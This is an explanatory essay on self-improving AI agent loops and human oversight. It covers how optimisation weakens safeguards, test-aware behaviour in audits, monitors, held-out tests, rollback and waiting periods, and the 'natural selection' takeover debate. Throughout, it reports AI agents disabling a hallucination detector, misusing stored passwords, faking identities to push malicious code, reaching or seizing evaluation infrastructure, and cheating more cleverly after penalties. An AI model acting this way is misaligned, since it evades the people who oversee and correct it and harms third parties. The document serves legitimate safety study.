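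The researchers planted most of these deletions, so the experiments don't show how often an ordinary loop would propose them. They therefore ran 18 loops in which a model freely rewrote the text to make the agent cheaper to run. The model seldom deleted a whole safeguard, but it often weakened the checks inside one. These loops accepted ten edits to safety text, seven of which relaxed a check.

So and colleagues also ran GEPA three times without planting any edits. All three final agents kept the rules about passwords word for word. But in two of them, GEPA had rewritten another part of the notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored details whenever needed. Both of these agents behaved safely with DeepSeek. With the weaker model, one misused passwords in 2 of 40 runs and the other in 5 of 40, while the original agent did so in none of 80.

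One remedy is to stop the loop from editing safety text. This worked well in four loops, but one of them added advice elsewhere against extra account checks. Another is to remove each safeguard in turn and accept an edit only if the others still protect the agent. This kept every loop protected, but on the server it also preserved safeguards that reduced task success by 35 percentage points.

### Does dropping the score cure the problem?

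Without task scores, a loop can't select an agent that scored well by luck or reward one for disabling a detector. It also has no benchmark to adapt to, which may be why ELITE's gains carried over better than those of the score-guided systems it was compared with. Some pressures on the agents remain, though, even when they aren't compared with each other.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that change themselves in response to feedback. Each assistant had access to a fictional person's emails, calendar, finances and health records, and could rewrite its operating instructions, memory procedures or tools as it worked. It received feedback on whether it had completed a task, but not on whether it had acted safely. It adopted changes without comparing scored versions of itself. The researchers then stopped the assistant from changing itself and tested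 its safety on new tasks.

The changes often solved one problem and caused another. One assistant built a tool that hid private details only when asked, rather than by default. Other assistants turned a shortcut that suited one request into a rule for all future requests, or took urgency as permission to skip confirmation.

In the main results, assistants that had changed themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests (44%), and matching assistants that had not changed themselves failed none. But the researchers had searched for tasks that produced this contrast, so 44% is not an estimate of how often such assistants fail in ordinary use. Across all the versions of the tasks tried during the search, the self-changing assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the others failed 833 (24%). This is a fairer comparison, although the search still favoured tasks likely to show a difference.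 Another limitation is that language models judged the results.

The self-changing assistants completed more of the safety-test tasks, 47% compared with 36%. Feedback about completion had pushed them toward finishing tasks, much as a task score would, even though no one used it to choose between assistants. A loop with no feedback could still drift if the model proposing the changes tends to favor speed or simplicity over caution.

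Dropping the score also removes evidence that a safeguard has been lost. When So and colleagues gave each hazard on the simulated server only one safeguard, so that nothing could mask its loss, the rule with 120 extra misuse checks rejected all 23 deletions that the simplest rule had accepted. A loop with only a validity check would not have had this evidence, because an agent still runs without the safeguard.

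Reading a model's reasoning can replace some of the lost information. Das and colleagues trained a monitor on the written reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5. In a test, it caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those caused by changed tools. A faulty tool can do harm even when the reasoning behind its use looks harmless.

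Developers can also measure an agent without letting the result guide the search. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest versions of an instruction on 64 questions that the loop never used. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The check stays unbiased only if it plays no part in selection. If a developer runs ten loops and keeps the one with the best result on those 64 questions, that result will be partly luck too.

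## What follows for human oversight?

Developers may be unable to control what a self-improving system proposes, but they can decide which proposals run. Harris builds this difference into his model of self-designing programs. The power to decide lasts only as long as people control the computers, and it helps only if they have some basis for rejecting a version.

### What an evaluation step gives an overseer

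An evaluation step creates a point at which a new version exists but hasn't yet replaced the old one. Autoresearch uses that point to undo edits that don't lower the loss. A developer could also use it to reject a version on safety grounds, and if the rejection is automatic, it can keep up with a fast loop.

Evaluation also tends to leave a record. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive held agent 96 as well as agent 114, so the researchers still had an honest agent after they found that agent 114 had disabled the hallucination detector. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how an incomplete evaluator can let an unsafe candidate with a high score survive and shape its successors. It adds that rescoring the same candidates with different versions of the evaluator can reveal changes in which ones are selected. If a repaired detector moved agent 114 down the ranking,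 for example, the researchers would know to re-examine all of that agent's descendants.

The test is also a written criterion that people can inspect without understanding the agents' code. A safety researcher can see that a benchmark has no task in which an agent would benefit from using another person's password. Such a gap is much harder to find in a model's judgement that a change looks good.

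But an evaluator has to run the new version, which can do harm before anyone can reject it. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by giving it internet access and asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes one case in which an agent invented several identities to persuade a real developer to approve malicious code. A search that tests hundreds of variants takes this kind of risk with each one.

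### Oversight when the scores are gone

Without task scores, an overseer has to rely on reading the changes, on validity checks and on the decision whether to use the result.

Reading can catch problems that a test misses, as it did with agent 114, but it can also raise false alarms and overlook real risks. In a study by So and colleagues, a language model reviewed the edits that the optimiser GEPA made to an agent's instructions. The reviewer flagged 17 rewrites as weakening a safety check, but 13 of them had made the check stricter. It also judged every safeguard in the three final agents intact, although GEPA had added a risky login instruction elsewhere in the notes of two of them. A careful person might do better, but couldn't read nearly as many edits.

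Validity checks could test for more than they do in ELITE. A loop can reject any version that misuses a password in a set of trap tasks, without ranking versions by how many ordinary tasks they solve. Dropping task scores therefore doesn't require dropping safety tests. But running these tests would lose some of the speed gained by dropping the scores. The largest misuse audit by So and colleagues took 120 runs per version. At that rate, ten rounds would need about 1,200 runs, more than the 810 task runs that the Darwin Gödel Machine used in the comparison with ELITE.

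Deciding when to let a new version do real work inside the company is more important than deciding when to release it. The release decision may come too late, because a new version can start editing its successor long before it reaches customers. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents inside laboratories have insider-level access to code, data and models, and that someone who compromised one could subtly influence future systems.

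A loop without scores also leaves people less time to review new agents. ELITE's searches took about five hours, and the one that Ren and colleagues examined produced seven merged agents. Anyone approving each of them would have had to read a new one about every 40 minutes.

Score-guided search produces more variants than deliberate inheritance, but a reviewer may have less to read before release. In the evolutionary runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, most of the search went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program. A reviewer can skip those branches if all the variants stay in a secure sandbox. Under deliberate inheritance, every accepted change becomes part of the agent, and later changes may depend on it.

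Loops with and without scores can also miss different harms. A score-guided loop can miss traits that its tests leave out, and it favours tricks that raise the score. A loop without scores doesn't reward those tricks, but it can miss a loss of ability, as happened on Polyglot with the ELITE variant that chose agents by comparing their code. A slow loss of caution could go unnoticed in the same way.

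### Is selection the danger or the safeguard?

Some researchers see the evaluation step itself as part of the problem. In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies will subject AI systems to natural selection. As Boudry and Friederich present the argument, AI development in a competitive economy will meet Lewontin's three conditions. Evolved creatures typically have drives to preserve themselves, dominate others and gather resources, so Hendrycks expects AI systems to acquire such drives too, even if no developer wants them to.

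In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) distinguish two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In the "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. For example, in Tierra, a program in which digital organisms copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, the organisms evolved into parasites, and into parasites of parasites, without any intelligence.

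Foresight wouldn't make an ecosystem of AI systems safer. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares directed change to bacteria picking up resistance genes from each other. A language model could predict which abilities it needs in order to spread, then find the code for them without waiting for a lucky mutation.

#### Which scenario fits today's systems?

Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step toward the ecosystem scenario because its search is open-ended and it improves its own coding ability. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the benchmarks, and that success on them largely determines which agents have offspring. Boudry seems right about this. No agent copied itself outside the researchers' control, and the researchers also fixed the rule for choosing parents.

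They disagree more deeply about what breeding can guarantee. Farmers bred animals for milk, meat or wool, which had little effect on whether people could control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and Müller and colleagues argue that this closes the cognitive gap that makes human control possible. Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. His example shows that skill needn't bring a wish to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with web access can cause trouble without any such wish, by cheating to complete its task.

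Another objection is that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model with downloadable weights, and different users may select for engagement, offensive hacking or the ability to evade filters. Boudry points out that medieval crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders with different preferences, so the breeds developed in many directions. Harm from an AI system bred for hacking would come from the breeder's intentions rather than blind evolution. This distinction about causes is fair, but it doesn't reduce the harm to people whose computers are hacked.

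In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that even careful breeding can go wrong, because tests of complex systems are "phenotypic". They show how a system behaved on the occasions when someone tested it, and they can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a failure occurs in a share p of runs, the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln 0.2 / ln(1 − p)

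If a new kind of misuse appears in 0.8% of runs, evaluators need about 200 runs to have an 80% chance of seeing it at least once, which matches a figure that So and colleagues calculate for their own tests. For a failure that appears once in 10,000 runs, evaluators need about 16,000. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its best agents on 200 tasks.

Boudry's main reassurance is that laboratories retrain models that deceive people, so deception lowers a model's chances of having successors. That holds only for deception that someone detects. The computer scientist Paul Christiano argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research likewise warns that imperfect control over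 reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Selection can therefore be a safeguard when overseers can measure the trait in question, but a danger when they can't. Both sides want humans to keep control of reproduction. Müller and colleagues call for that control to be central, and Boudry agrees that agents able to replicate in the wild should probably be illegal.

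ELITE doesn't fully match either scenario. Its agents don't compete to reproduce, which removes much of what worries Hendrycks. But people don't set the criteria for success inside the loop, because a model determines which changes are inherited. Its developers control the process through the validity checks and the choice of whether to keep running it.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest a more practical way to classify such systems. They would check whether a system creates new copies autonomously, passes on lasting changes, can produce variation, is under selection pressure, and has access to tools such as browsers, cloud computers or robots. Dropping task scores weakens the selection pressure but leaves the other four properties unchanged.

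### Can current tests bear this weight?

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. All three depend on seeing how a model normally behaves, but a model that recognises a test can behave differently during it.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Monitoring often relies on a second model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

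A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring whether models act on it. An investigator used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, and a judge then scored how far awareness of a test had shaped the model's choices. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the audit linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, or it might treat the harm as unreal and become less careful.

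A made-up case shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during an audit, the audit will measure

0.04 × 10% = 0.4%

and an audit of 120 runs would have a 62% chance of seeing no misbehaviour at all. A self-improvement loop that selected on this audit would prefer the model to one that misbehaved in 1% of runs everywhere, although the second model would be ten times safer in use. Selection could thus make the problem worse by favouring systems that recognise tests.

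Experts can disagree about what a good result means, as they did after AISI's hacking tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

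#### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, may be the most detailed public attempt to rest a safety argument on this kind of evidence. Its case on misalignment has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another, which rests partly on Anthropic's alignment tests, is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic has failed to find. The report lists among its limitations that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than Anthropic believes.

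METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

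If a self-improving system is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, its overseers have less reason to think it safe after each successful round of improvement.

### Which measures have evidence behind them?

#### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

The case for separating an agent from its evaluator is strong. Zhang and colleagues had to hide their detection code from the agents. AISI found that a later model, given a misconfigured test that was impossible to solve, had run code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. Christiano describes another case from 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster running their evaluation.

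These incidents show that hiding a file isn't enough and that the evaluator should run on machines the agent cannot reach. Agent 114 removed the evidence its test relied on, so the overseer has to protect that evidence too.

#### Freezing safety text

So and colleagues provide direct experimental evidence for this measure, though only in two simulated settings. On their simulated server, they prevented the loop from editing one safeguard, the rule about asking the owner first. All six loops kept the agent protected, even though they deleted other safeguards that reduced task success. The protection lowered task success by 5 percentage points, far less than testing the agent with each safeguard removed in turn did.

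Someone still has to know which text matters, and an edit elsewhere can work against the frozen rule. So et al. also advise retesting the agent whenever it is switched to a different model.

#### Private held-out tests

Held-out tests are good at exposing false gains. GEPA's agents improved by up to 22 points on the tasks used to choose them, but they solved 35% to 45% of new tasks, compared with 40% for the starting agent. There is less evidence that held-out tests reveal unsafe behaviour, especially in models that identify a situation as a possible test. The tests also have to stay private. Transformer reports that in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's models used stolen credentials and unknown software flaws to get the answers to the problem they were working on.

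#### Scoring by objective outcomes

Harris's advice to use objective tests can also apply to safety. So and colleagues counted password misuse from records of what the agent did in other users' accounts rather than from a language model's judgment. Their audit on the simulated server, which kept every lone safeguard in place, also relied on outcomes.

Objective tests can still have loopholes, as some of AlphaEvolve's did. Many things overseers care about, such as honesty over a long project, also have no obvious outcome to count.

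#### Rollback

Archives clearly help a search recover from bad edits, but the evidence for rollback as a safety measure is mostly indirect. Rana and Singh, in a letter that contains no test data, propose that developers keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and model changes, and that every agent variant be signed and revocable.

To roll back a system, a developer has to know which version was the last safe one, which is difficult if safeguards disappear one at a time while behaviour stays good. Rollback also can't retrieve a stolen file or unsend a message to a stranger. Anthropic's risk report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and rollback helps mainly with the reversible ones.

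#### Waiting periods

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", he presented the wait as an experiment.

That summer's incidents are the best evidence on whether 14 days is long enough. According to Transformer, people took at least several days to detect the unwanted behaviour in every incident, and in some cases weeks or months. A two-week wait would therefore have been long enough for the quickest discoveries but not the slowest, and it would help only if people used the time to look for problems.

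Waiting can still limit how far an undetected fault spreads. If a fault takes 60 days to find, a loop that produces a new generation every day would pass it on about 60 times in that period, while a loop that waits 14 days between generations would pass it on about four times. The benefit is much smaller for foundation models, which already take months to train, and largest for agents such as ELITE that can rewrite themselves several times in an afternoon. Anthropic's wait applies to new frontier models, so it wouldn't slow a loop that only edits the scaffold around an existing model.
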